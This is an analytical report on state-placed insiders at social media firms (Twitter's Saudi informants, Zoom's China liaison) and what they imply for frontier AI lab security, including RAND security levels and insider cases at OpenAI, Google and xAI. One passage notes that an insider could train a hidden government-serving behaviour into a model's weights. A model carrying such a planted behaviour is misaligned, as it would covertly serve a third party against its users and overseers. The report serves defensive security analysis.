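# What State-Placed Insiders at Social Media Firms Imply for the Security of Frontier AI Labs

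## What a state-placed insider is and what an AI lab has to protect

Some employees of social media and communications companies can look up what users write, whom they write to and where they log in. A government that wants those details about a critic can ask the company through legal channels, hack it, or find someone inside who will help. US prosecutors have charged Twitter employees with passing users' details to Saudi Arabia, and a Zoom employee with helping the Chinese authorities to shut down critics' meetings. Frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the most capable level, now hold similar private conversations, as well as models and research that Twitter and Zoom never had to guard. The lessons an AI lab should take from the two cases depend on whom an insider works for and what that person can reach.

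### Insiders and the governments behind them

An insider is a person whose job gives them legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge, such as a researcher who trains models or a contractor who services the air conditioning. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a broader definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, which includes anyone who has or had authorised access, so someone who resigned last year still counts. The broader definition makes some sense for an AI lab, because much of its valuable knowledge is in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats former employees as a separate route of attack for that reason.

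A state-placed insider is an insider who acts for a government. Governments get such people in three ways.

A government can recruit someone who already has the job. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, lists this as "bribes and cooperation", which covers paid help, a small favour for a friendly contact, and the employee who already has a grudge or a cause. Sometimes the employee makes the first approach. *Insider Threat*, a training sheet from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), cites a report on known American spies in which 70% had volunteered. The figure covers only identified spies who betrayed the US government, so it is a poor guide to how many engineers would do the same, but it is still a reason for labs to watch for volunteers as well as approaches from outside.

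A state can also train its own agent and help that agent become a strong applicant for a sensitive role, which RAND calls candidate placement. RAND judges this expensive and effective, and a state that does it at scale can draw on agents it trained long before it chose the target. The applicant may use a real name and real qualifications, or a false identity. Remote work makes a false identity easier to keep up, since the employer may never meet the person it has hired. CISA added material on remote and hybrid work when it updated its guidance for employers in September 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

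A government can also pressure an employee by threatening relatives, seizing property, or invoking a legal duty to assist the security services. The employee may then help without any sympathy for the cause. If there is a legal duty to assist, refusing may itself break the law. An intelligence service that has no leverage over someone can create it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe persuading a person to do a small improper thing that seems harmless, then revealing that it was a serious offence and threatening to report it. According to RAND, whole organisations also have a much harder time protecting models in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically.

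How a state gains an insider matters because each route evades a different defence. A background check might catch an applicant with an invented past. It does nothing to stop a foreign official from befriending an engineer three years later, and little to protect against an engineer with a clean record who has just come under pressure through a police visit to their parents.

An employee who steals for a rival company, or to found one, is not a state-placed insider, even if the stolen files are identical. CISA likewise lists espionage separately from intellectual property theft. A commercial thief needs to make money from the theft, usually soon, whereas a government can fund an operation that never earns anything, leave its helper in the job for years, and offer shelter afterwards. An investigator may be unable to tell the two apart at first, because the same download appears in the access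 log. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who cannot use a stolen technique can sell it to an actor with more resources, so a thief who starts out alone may end up dealing with a state. They also describe elicitation, in which a stranger draws technical details out of a researcher over dinner, and the researcher leaks them without knowingly working for anyone outside the lab.

Misuse by a company's own management is a different problem. If executives decide to read users' messages or hand them to a government, nobody has deceived the company, and the remedies lie with regulators, courts and boards. The same is true if a government gains influence over the company through investments or grants. But insider risk and management misuse are harder to separate at an AI lab than at a social media platform, because a person with full access to a model that can automate AI research could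 do catastrophic harm whether or not a state had sent them. For models with that capability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that bind every employee and contractor, including the chief executive.

### Four things worth taking

**User conversations** are people's messages to a chatbot and its replies, along with the users' account details. A state might want them, as it wanted Twitter's records, to learn who its critics are, where they live and what they are planning. People also bring chatbots drafts, legal worries and medical questions that they would never post, so one account can reveal a lot about someone who has published nothing.

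**Model weights** are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a trained model. A state might want them because they give it a finished frontier model without the cost of training one, and without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). To run the model, whoever holds the weights needs only enough computers and the model's architecture (the layout of its parts), which an engineer might work out from the weights. The files are terabytes in size, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice.

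An insider could alter a model's weights as well as steal them, for instance by training in a hidden behaviour that serves a government. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes this loss of integrity from a loss of confidentiality and argues that it gets too little attention. Anthropic (2026) says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its security work must prevent theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models.

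**Algorithmic secrets** are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, held in code, documents and people's heads. A state might want them because they would help it build successive generations of its own frontier models. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Some of the ideas behind these gains fit into a few sentences, so an insider could pass them on without copying a file.

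Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that stealing American labs' secrets would help China as much as making its computing cluster ten or more times larger. He extrapolated that multiple from past trends. He also argued that labs had to secure their secrets years before their weights, since they were already working out the methods behind future models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the value lower for most thieves, because a training recipe is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Both views suggest that the few states with a serious AI industry of their own would gain the most.

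**Plans discussed by executives** include release dates, unannounced capabilities, chip purchases, negotiations with governments and the lab's own security arrangements. A state might use them to predict what a lab or its home government will do next, or to find a weak point for a later theft. CISA counts people entrusted with future plans as insiders. Such plans are often spoken but never written down, and a hidden microphone can record them. An OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to a charge arising from a recording device in an executive conference room.

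### RAND's security levels

Discussions of lab security usually use the five security levels from RAND's 2024 report. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
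| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

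The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts rather than tests of working systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND words its claims more cautiously at higher levels. It says an SL4 system can "likely" thwart most of the operations it faces, but describes its claim for SL5 only as plausible, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach.

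Insiders enter the scale at SL3, where the typical insider is a disgruntled employee with plenty of access and few resources. A state-placed insider has the same access plus the money, training and patience of an SL4 or SL5 attacker, so a lab at SL3 has not shown that it can stop one.

In May 2025, according to the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps, the company amended ASL-3, the security standard it then applied to its most capable models, to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The earlier wording had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised. Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for more dangerous models, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier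 companies at broadly SL3 today. If that is right, most labs cannot claim to withstand a state-placed insider.

The 2024 scale is still current, with additions. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, kept the five classes of attacker, renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights) and added ISL1 to ISL5 for algorithmic secrets, which they call insights. A lab can be at different levels on the two scales, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for secrets. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun turning the top level into a standard for AI data centres. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes insider security in that effort, along with cyber, physical and supply chain security.

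None of these scales has levels for user conversations. A lab could guard its weights at SL4 and still let hundreds of support staff open any customer's chats. Conversations are also the asset that labs most clearly have in common with Twitter and Zoom, so the platforms' experience is more useful here than RAND's levels.

### The steps of an insider operation

Platforms and labs may be alike at one step of an operation and differ at the next, so it helps to compare them step by step. The first step is motive, which includes both what the government wants and why the employee agrees to help. Next is access, which is what the employee can already reach through the job without breaking any rule. Extraction is getting the material out. A critic's phone number fits on a scrap of paper and an employee can memorize a training method, but terabytes of weights have to cross a network or leave on a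 device.

Use is what the government does with what the insider provides. It can act on a name and address the same day, but it needs a data centre to run stolen weights and a research team to apply stolen methods. Detection is the company noticing the insider's activity, which is most likely when the insider has to use a system that keeps records. Response covers the time between first suspicion and the employee's last day, which can be short because a government that learns its helper is under suspicion has a strong reason to get that person out of the country.

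## How insiders at Twitter and Zoom were recruited and what they did

In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy in the United States asked Twitter to verify a news personality's account with the blue badge that then marked public figures' accounts as genuine. Twitter passed the request to Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who had joined five months earlier to manage media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. He invited the firm to send him any other requests concerning the Saudi government. *Criminal Complaint*, the affidavit that FBI agent Letitia Wu swore in November 2019 to obtain arrest warrants, traces the Saudi operation inside Twitter to this exchange.

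### First contact and payment

In May a business council in Virginia asked Abouammo to arrange a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. The visitors on 13 June included Bader Binasaker (also spelled al-Asaker), the right-hand man of Mohammed bin Salman, now crown prince, who at the time ran his father's private office. That day Binasaker asked for help verifying the prince's account. He and Abouammo exchanged contact details, and Binasaker followed up with a short phone call and two photographs of the visit. None of this was improper. Half of Twitter's users in the region lived in Saudi Arabia, and Abouammo's job was to look after influential people there, according to the court records in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026).

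In November Ahmed Almutairi asked Abouammo for an urgent meeting about their "mutual interest", and they met outside Twitter's office. Almutairi ran a Saudi social media company and had come to California on a student visa to learn English. Two weeks later Abouammo was in London for a company conference, and Binasaker came from Paris for a day to see him. Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell online for $42,000. Twitter required staff to report and return any gift worth more than $100. The two men also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption.

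Within a week of the London meeting, Abouammo opened @mujtahidd's record in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that displayed a user's email address, phone number and IP address (which identifies an internet connection and often reveals its rough location). He opened it on seven days between 12 December and 24 February. In January Binasaker emailed a dossier to Abouammo's personal address, arguing that @mujtahidd broke both Saudi law and Twitter's rules. A few days later he phoned Abouammo seven times in one day. In February he complained about a second account, @HSANATT, which impersonated a Saudi official, and Abouammo looked up its email address too.

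Binasaker paid Abouammo through a bank account in Lebanon. The account, in the name of Abouammo's father, was opened in Beirut the day Binasaker forwarded his complaint about @HSANATT, and Binasaker wired $100,000 to it ten days later. Abouammo moved part of the money to the United States in transfers of about $10,000, some of them labelled "family fund". Binasaker sent another $100,000 in July 2015 and the same amount again in January 2016, after Abouammo had left Twitter for a job in Seattle. Abouammo responded to the July payment by asking whether Binasaker needed anything from Twitter, and he kept pressing former colleagues to verify Saudi officials' accounts.

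Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of safety and integrity, testified that Abouammo's team needed Profile Viewer only to check whether someone else could take over an inactive username, according to Courthouse News' *Trial of ex-Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudi Arabia opens*. The trial judge, Edward Chen, described a broader purpose, saying that Twitter gave partnership managers the tool to assess verification requests and complaints. On either account, it is hard to see why a partnerships manager would need to open one critic's record on seven different days.

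Money is the obvious motive, and an acquaintance at a rival company told BuzzFeed News that Abouammo liked money. Abouammo also told the FBI that he left Twitter partly because of "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts. A former colleague said nobody at Twitter had warned the media team to expect such approaches. Another said he himself had refused many requests for private information, and that US, British and Israeli security agencies had also pressed the team.

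### The engineer with better access

Ali Alzabarah could see far more of Twitter's data about a user than Abouammo could. He was a site reliability engineer, one of the people who keep a service running, and his access included details of the device and browser a person used and a log of everything that person had done on the platform. Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen who had come to the United States in 2005 on a Saudi scholarship. Abouammo knew he was looking for work back in Saudi Arabia and introduced him to Binasaker.

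Alzabarah's recruitment looked much like a job search. In February 2015 Almutairi phoned him, had dinner with him and received his CV. In May Binasaker travelled to Washington with an official Saudi delegation, and Alzabarah flew across the country to meet him, staying less than twelve hours. Alzabarah messaged his wife that the prince's office had asked him to come. On 21 May, a week after the trip, he opened @mujtahidd's record. When Abouammo left Twitter the next day, Binasaker still had Alzabarah inside the company.

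Wu alleges that Alzabarah had looked up more than 6,000 users by 18 November, about 5,500 of them on a single day, 14 June, possibly with bulk searches. He looked up the other 500 or so over six months, some within minutes of a phone call with Binasaker.

On 29 May, for example, Alzabarah alternated between calls with Binasaker and lookups of two accounts, all within an hour. Later that day the Saudi authorities sent Twitter emergency disclosure requests for both accounts. US law lets a company answer such requests voluntarily when it believes someone's life is in danger, and Twitter granted them. One of the two accounts had posted pictures of a home-made bomb. At least 33 of the usernames Alzabarah looked up also appeared in Saudi emergency requests, so his work partly overlapped with a legal channel. But he opened the record for @mujtahidd on at least nine days, and the Saudi authorities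 made no emergency request for it in that time.

The best evidence that Alzabarah's lookups reached the Saudi government comes from 6 June, when he accessed four users' accounts within half an hour. Less than five hours later, Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his own email account. For one, he had a likely name, an age of about 22, an IP address, the time of the last login and the type of phone, an iPhone. He recorded that another went back and forth between Turkey and Iraq. A third normally used encryption but had signed in without it once, twelve days earlier, and Binasaker had the IP address from that login. Twitter could not have supplied all this officially, because it had received no emergency request for two of the accounts and had answered the request about the iPhone user before that user's last login.

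Saudi officials wanted users' email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and dates of birth, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Together these details can be enough to identify and locate the person behind an anonymous account. Alzabarah's job was to keep the site running, which did not require looking up individual users. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah might have had "grandfathered" access to Profile Viewer, meaning old access that nobody had removed.

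Notes in Alzabarah's Apple account show what he hoped to get in return. In June he wondered whether he qualified for a reward the Saudi government had just announced, apparently for information that prevented terrorist attacks. In July, on leave in Saudi Arabia and still looking up accounts, he complained that others had taken credit for his work. He wanted help with a problem his father had and a permanent position that would secure his family's future. "The issue is not purely financial," he wrote. In November, after a promotion at Twitter, he drafted a message thanking Binasaker for his support and saying he was even happier about the work they did together. Twitter confronted him on 2 December, and the next day he flew to Saudi Arabia, where he went to work for Binasaker's foundation.

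The two men would have shown different warning signs. Abouammo was an American with a job that involved meeting people, unexplained money and an expensive watch. Alzabarah was a quiet engineer whose CV showed his ties to Saudi Arabia, and Wu describes no wire transfers to him. He wanted a career and recognition, which a government can offer without transferring money.

### What the jury found

Only Abouammo has stood trial. Alzabarah and Almutairi are also charged with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia, but both left the United States before prosecutors filed the charge, and it remains unproven.

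Abouammo's lawyer told the jury that his client had been doing his job. He argued that Twitter had promised to be more responsive to Saudi Arabia and that an expensive gift was normal in such a business relationship. He also said there was no evidence that Abouammo had shown private data to anyone. In August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo on six of eleven counts.

| Charge | Jury's verdict in 2022 | After the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026 |
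|---|---|---|
| Acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government | Guilty | Conviction stands |
| Conspiracy to commit wire and honest services fraud | Guilty | Conviction stands |
| Wire and honest services fraud (six counts) | Guilty on one, not guilty on five | The one conviction stands |
| International money laundering (two counts) | Guilty on both | Convictions stand |
| Falsifying a record in a federal investigation | Guilty | Conviction reversed because the trial took place in the wrong district |

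The single fraud conviction concerns a direct message from July 2015, after Abouammo had left Twitter. The lawyer's point about missing evidence was partly right. Twitter's logs established the lookups and bank records established the payments, but nobody recovered the WhatsApp messages in which, according to prosecutors, Abouammo passed the details on. Chen acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of the handover but found the circumstantial evidence significant. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the handover as fact in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), but at trial it was inferred from the timing of the emails, calls, lookups and payments.

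Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison, below the advisory range of 70 to 87 months, and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld every conviction but threw out the sentence because Chen had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). The Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports that Abouammo left prison in June 2025 while his appeal continued.

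The Supreme Court considered only the charge of falsifying a record. In October 2018, two FBI agents from the San Francisco area visited Abouammo at home in Seattle and asked for proof that the Saudi money was for consulting. He went upstairs, made up an invoice while they waited, and emailed it to one of them. The justices ruled unanimously that this charge must be tried where the defendant falsified the document, which was Seattle, not San Francisco. They sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, leaving Abouammo with five convictions and no valid sentence.

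### Harm to account holders

Proving that a lookup led to an arrest is harder than proving the lookup happened. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker in Riyadh, mocked the Saudi government's economic record from an anonymous Twitter account. Security officers took him from his office in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison followed by a 20-year travel ban. At Abouammo's sentencing, the sister of a man whose story matches al-Sadhan's testified that his captors had tortured him with beatings and electric shocks, and that he had since disappeared. In 2023 al-Sadhan and his sister sued Twitter, Saudi Arabia, Abouammo, Alzabarah and Almutairi, alleging a racketeering scheme to silence critics abroad. How the Saudi government connected him to the account "remains a mystery", according to the Associated Press report *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after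 being exposed* (Fortune, 2023).

There is firmer evidence that someone looked up Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi critic with asylum in Canada and a friend of the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi. In February 2016 Twitter told him that a "bug" had let another account view his email address and phone number. According to the FBI's affidavit, Alzabarah twice opened the record of an unnamed critic with asylum in Canada, and Abdulaziz believes he is that critic. He sued Twitter for failing to tell him what had really happened, which Twitter denied. Abdulaziz also believes that the authorities arrested and tortured some users in Saudi Arabia, but BuzzFeed News could not confirm this.

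The @mujtahidd account was reportedly hacked on 28 September 2015. Alzabarah opened the account's record that day and the day before. Twitter told the owner that someone appeared to have compromised the account. The timing is suspicious, but it does not establish who broke in or whether the lookups helped.

### An alleged government agent on the payroll

Peiter Zatko, who ran security at Twitter from 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022, alleged that the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire at least one of its agents. He made the allegation in a whistleblower complaint to US regulators and the Justice Department, which became public in the same month as Abouammo's conviction. He also wrote that Twitter had tolerated foreign governments' attempts to exploit its staff and had "agents on Twitter payroll". Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for poor leadership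 and performance, and that his account was false and full of inaccuracies.

Zatko was well placed to know, but he also had a grievance against the company. If he was right, a government chose the employee and used its power over Twitter to get that person hired, so a better background check would have helped little.

### Zoom's liaison with the Chinese authorities

Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, worked for Zoom in China as a security technical leader. He was officially the company's "primary liaison" with Chinese law enforcement and intelligence services, according to Axios' *U.S. charges against Zoom executive highlight tech's China problem* (2020). A company that operates in China may well need someone in that role, but it also lets the authorities contact an employee without a pretext, whereas Binasaker needed an office tour to make first contact.

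In December 2020 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Jin over video meetings that users outside China had hosted that May and June to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* lists the charges as conspiracy to commit interstate harassment and conspiracy to unlawfully transfer means of identification. Prosecutors accuse Jin of working with the Chinese government to break up the meetings. He allegedly used fake evidence that users supported terrorism and child pornography, according to the trade site Commsrisk. Such evidence gives a platform an ordinary reason to close a meeting, so colleagues acting in good faith could end up doing what the government wanted.

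Jin also allegedly sent private data on some users in the United States to China's Ministry of State Security, but the main harm in the case came from ending meetings and suspending accounts. An employee who can do this can silence people without copying any data about them, and a company that watches only for data leaving its systems would miss it.

The U.S. Department of Justice later widened the case to ten defendants, including six officers of China's Ministry of Public Security and two officials of the country's internet regulator. Zoom confirmed that Jin had worked for the company and fired him. On the day Jin was charged, Zoom disclosed that it had given several US prosecutors and regulators information about its dealings with China and other governments, according to Fortune (2020). Prosecutors charged Jin in his absence, so the claims against him, like those against Alzabarah, are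 allegations.

His motive is less clear than those of the two Twitter employees. He lived under the government he allegedly helped, and American officials had already warned that Beijing might compel staff in China to hand over company data. He may have agreed with his contacts, feared them, or treated their requests as part of his job. The government would not have needed to know his motive as long as he complied.

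### Lookups on a company's own behalf

In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese company that built TikTok, acknowledged that employees investigating leaks to the press had obtained TikTok data on journalists, including their IP addresses. They wanted to see whether the journalists had been in the same places as ByteDance staff. Four employees lost their jobs. Their lookups were technically similar to those Alzabarah allegedly made, but they were working on the company's own leak investigation and were not state-placed insiders. Training staff to report approaches from foreign officials would not have stopped them.

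### What the operations cost

Binasaker's three payments and the watch came to about $342,000, and a third of that went to Abouammo more than seven months after he left Twitter. Even an SL3 attacker on RAND's scale could afford that. The operation also took Almutairi's time and the promise of a career for Alzabarah, but this was still little to give for an engineer's access to information about almost any Twitter user. The Chinese government may have paid Jin nothing, since Zoom was already paying his salary.

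Neither government needed much from its insider, because it already knew whom it was targeting. Binasaker supplied the account names, and the answers fit in a short note. The Tiananmen organisers had announced their meetings themselves. Apart from the 5,500 lookups on 14 June, little of this activity looked like mass data theft. An insider who opened one critic's record once, during a normal working day, would have been even harder to distinguish from a colleague handling a complaint.

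## Insider cases at AI developers, and how the motives compare

The insiders at Twitter, and allegedly the one at Zoom, helped governments find or silence particular people. Insiders at AI developers have instead faced accusations over recorded meetings, chip designs and files about an unreleased product. A jury found that a Google engineer meant to benefit China. Prosecutors suspect a Saudi connection in the OpenAI case but have not charged one. A dispute at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears to have involved no government.

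### A recorder behind a television at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) set out the allegations four days later.

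The engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. His job gave him access to the building, but he was not authorized to enter the conference room or attend meetings there. Security cameras recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery. Company leaders met government officials and other executives in the room, and often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

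To find the right room, he allegedly used a "productivity tool" at work. Prosecutors say he asked it about building addresses, the size of meeting rooms, room calendars, where executives sat and where outside partners met the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) cites BBC News as dating the questions to between 17 August and 16 September. In one, he asked for that day's meeting in a particular room. The wording suggests an AI assistant, though prosecutors have not named the product. A new employee might innocently ask any one of these questions, but an insider who can ask a tool all of them does not have to ask a colleague, who might wonder why an engineer wants to know where the executives meet.

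Between 24 and 30 September, someone using an account linked to the engineer's wife also asked a chatbot how to build a continuous recorder, connect it to Wi-Fi, listen remotely and encrypt its memory card. Some prompts on 27 and 28 September concerned the recorder's MAC address, a number that identifies one piece of hardware. OpenAI had not yet found the device, so whoever typed those prompts probably had it or had helped to set it up. Prosecutors connect the account to the engineer because it shared several identifiers with his own account, which is good evidence but does not prove who typed the prompts.

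On 5 October, five days after the discovery, a camera recorded the engineer entering the conference room and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, identity card and a second, similar recorder.

OpenAI and the FBI described the first device differently. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), OpenAI called it sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a design meant to evade detection, and said it had evidence that the engineer planned to place others. The FBI's complaint, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*, describes a thumb-sized object with a microphone that could connect to a camera.

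Both descriptions could be accurate, since a hobbyist can put encryption and remote listening on a cheap circuit board. But they suggest different operations. An intelligence service could have given the engineer a finished device and would not have wanted him to ask a commercial chatbot how to build one. If he typed those prompts, they are weak evidence that no state equipped him. A government could still have asked for the recordings or received them.

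Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many of them touching on possible trade secrets, according to CNBC's account in Bot Mutiny. The recordings date from throughout September. If those dates are right, most of the recordings cannot have come from a device installed behind the television on the 28th, so there must have been another recorder or another location. OpenAI, which found one hidden device, apparently missed several weeks of other recording.

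The recordings covered customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* that prosecutors accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. In October OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. On the public evidence, the main loss was of executives' plans and discussions, which security around the weights would not have protected.

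### The Saudi job offer and the charge he faces

Prosecutors say the engineer was in frequent contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to return home and join a planned AI venture. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) relays WIRED's account of an exchange in May 2026. The royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed the engineer more than the United States did, and the engineer replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He had also told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested.

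Those messages, as reported, contain no request for secrets. Recruiters contact AI engineers all the time, and a Saudi citizen with a decade of Silicon Valley experience is an obvious person for a Saudi venture to call. But the messages do give him a possible reason to collect OpenAI's plans, since a new venture would find them useful whether or not anyone had asked for them. In October, prosecutors left his motive open, writing that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

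The two sides also disagree about his travel. He had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October for himself, his wife and their newborn son, and prosecutors said he had been "mere days" from absconding. His lawyers replied that the family was going for about two months of paternity leave, and that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the devices were allegedly installed. But he had allegedly begun asking about meeting rooms on 17 August, so the purchase date is weak evidence that the trip was unrelated to them.

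His lawyers also pointed out that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and held permanent residence since 2020. He was due to have a US citizenship interview in November. Someone planning to leave for good would have little use for that interview, although he could have applied long before his plans changed.

His wife and son left the country the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for their tickets. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and intended to return, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail, whatever the amount, an offer the judge, Alex Tse, compared to a blank cheque. Consulates often help citizens jailed abroad, so the offer is not evidence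 that he worked for Saudi Arabia, but it did make him harder to hold to a bail agreement.

On 6 November the engineer pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. After a hearing on 17 November, the court set his trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Tse had ordered him held in October but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over.

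"There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said at that hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. In early December, prosecutors asked to return the engineer to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). His lawyer said he was complying with every condition of his release (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

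Senior US officials have called the case a matter of national security, but prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The interception charge does not require them to show who would have received the recordings. To convict Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, prosecutors had to prove that he had agreed to work under a foreign government's direction or control, and they had bank transfers as evidence. No comparable payment or instruction has become public in the OpenAI case, so the evidence does not yet show that a state placed the engineer there.

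### Linwei Ding and Google's data centre designs

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as an engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced his arrest for copying Google's trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

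Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages describing Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He pasted material from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The material was knowledge of how to train and run models at scale, not a finished model, so it belongs with algorithmic secrets.

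In June 2022, soon after he began the copying, the head of a young Chinese technology company offered him the post of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He then spent several months in China helping the company raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company and was its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He did not tell Google about either company, and at one point while he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google office to make him appear to be at work.

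Late in 2023, Ding applied to a talent plan in Shanghai. Under such plans, Chinese authorities offer researchers abroad salaries, research money or laboratory space in return for bringing their knowledge to China. He wrote in his application that his work would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by working on a supercomputer and custom AI chips.

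His lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets, since thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected this argument, but it is still uncomfortable for any developer that shares its designs widely among staff.

Under US law, a thief commits economic espionage if he intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, even if no government asked for it. Ding's conviction therefore establishes whom he meant to help, but not whether any official recruited him or even knew about the files before he applied for support. He may have been a volunteer who took the material first and looked for a backer afterwards. If so, the usual warning sign, contact from a foreign official, would have been useless for catching him early.

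He could also have hoped for ordinary commercial success. State bodies in China buy a great deal of computing and finance many start-ups, so a founder who wants customers and investors there has good reason to approach them. Serving a government and building a business may then be the same activity, and an employer that sorted its risks into "state" and "commercial" would have had trouble placing him.

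### Theft between rivals at xAI

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer who had worked on its Grok models. The company alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal device in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. According to xAI, he admitted in a meeting that he had taken files and tried to hide it. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

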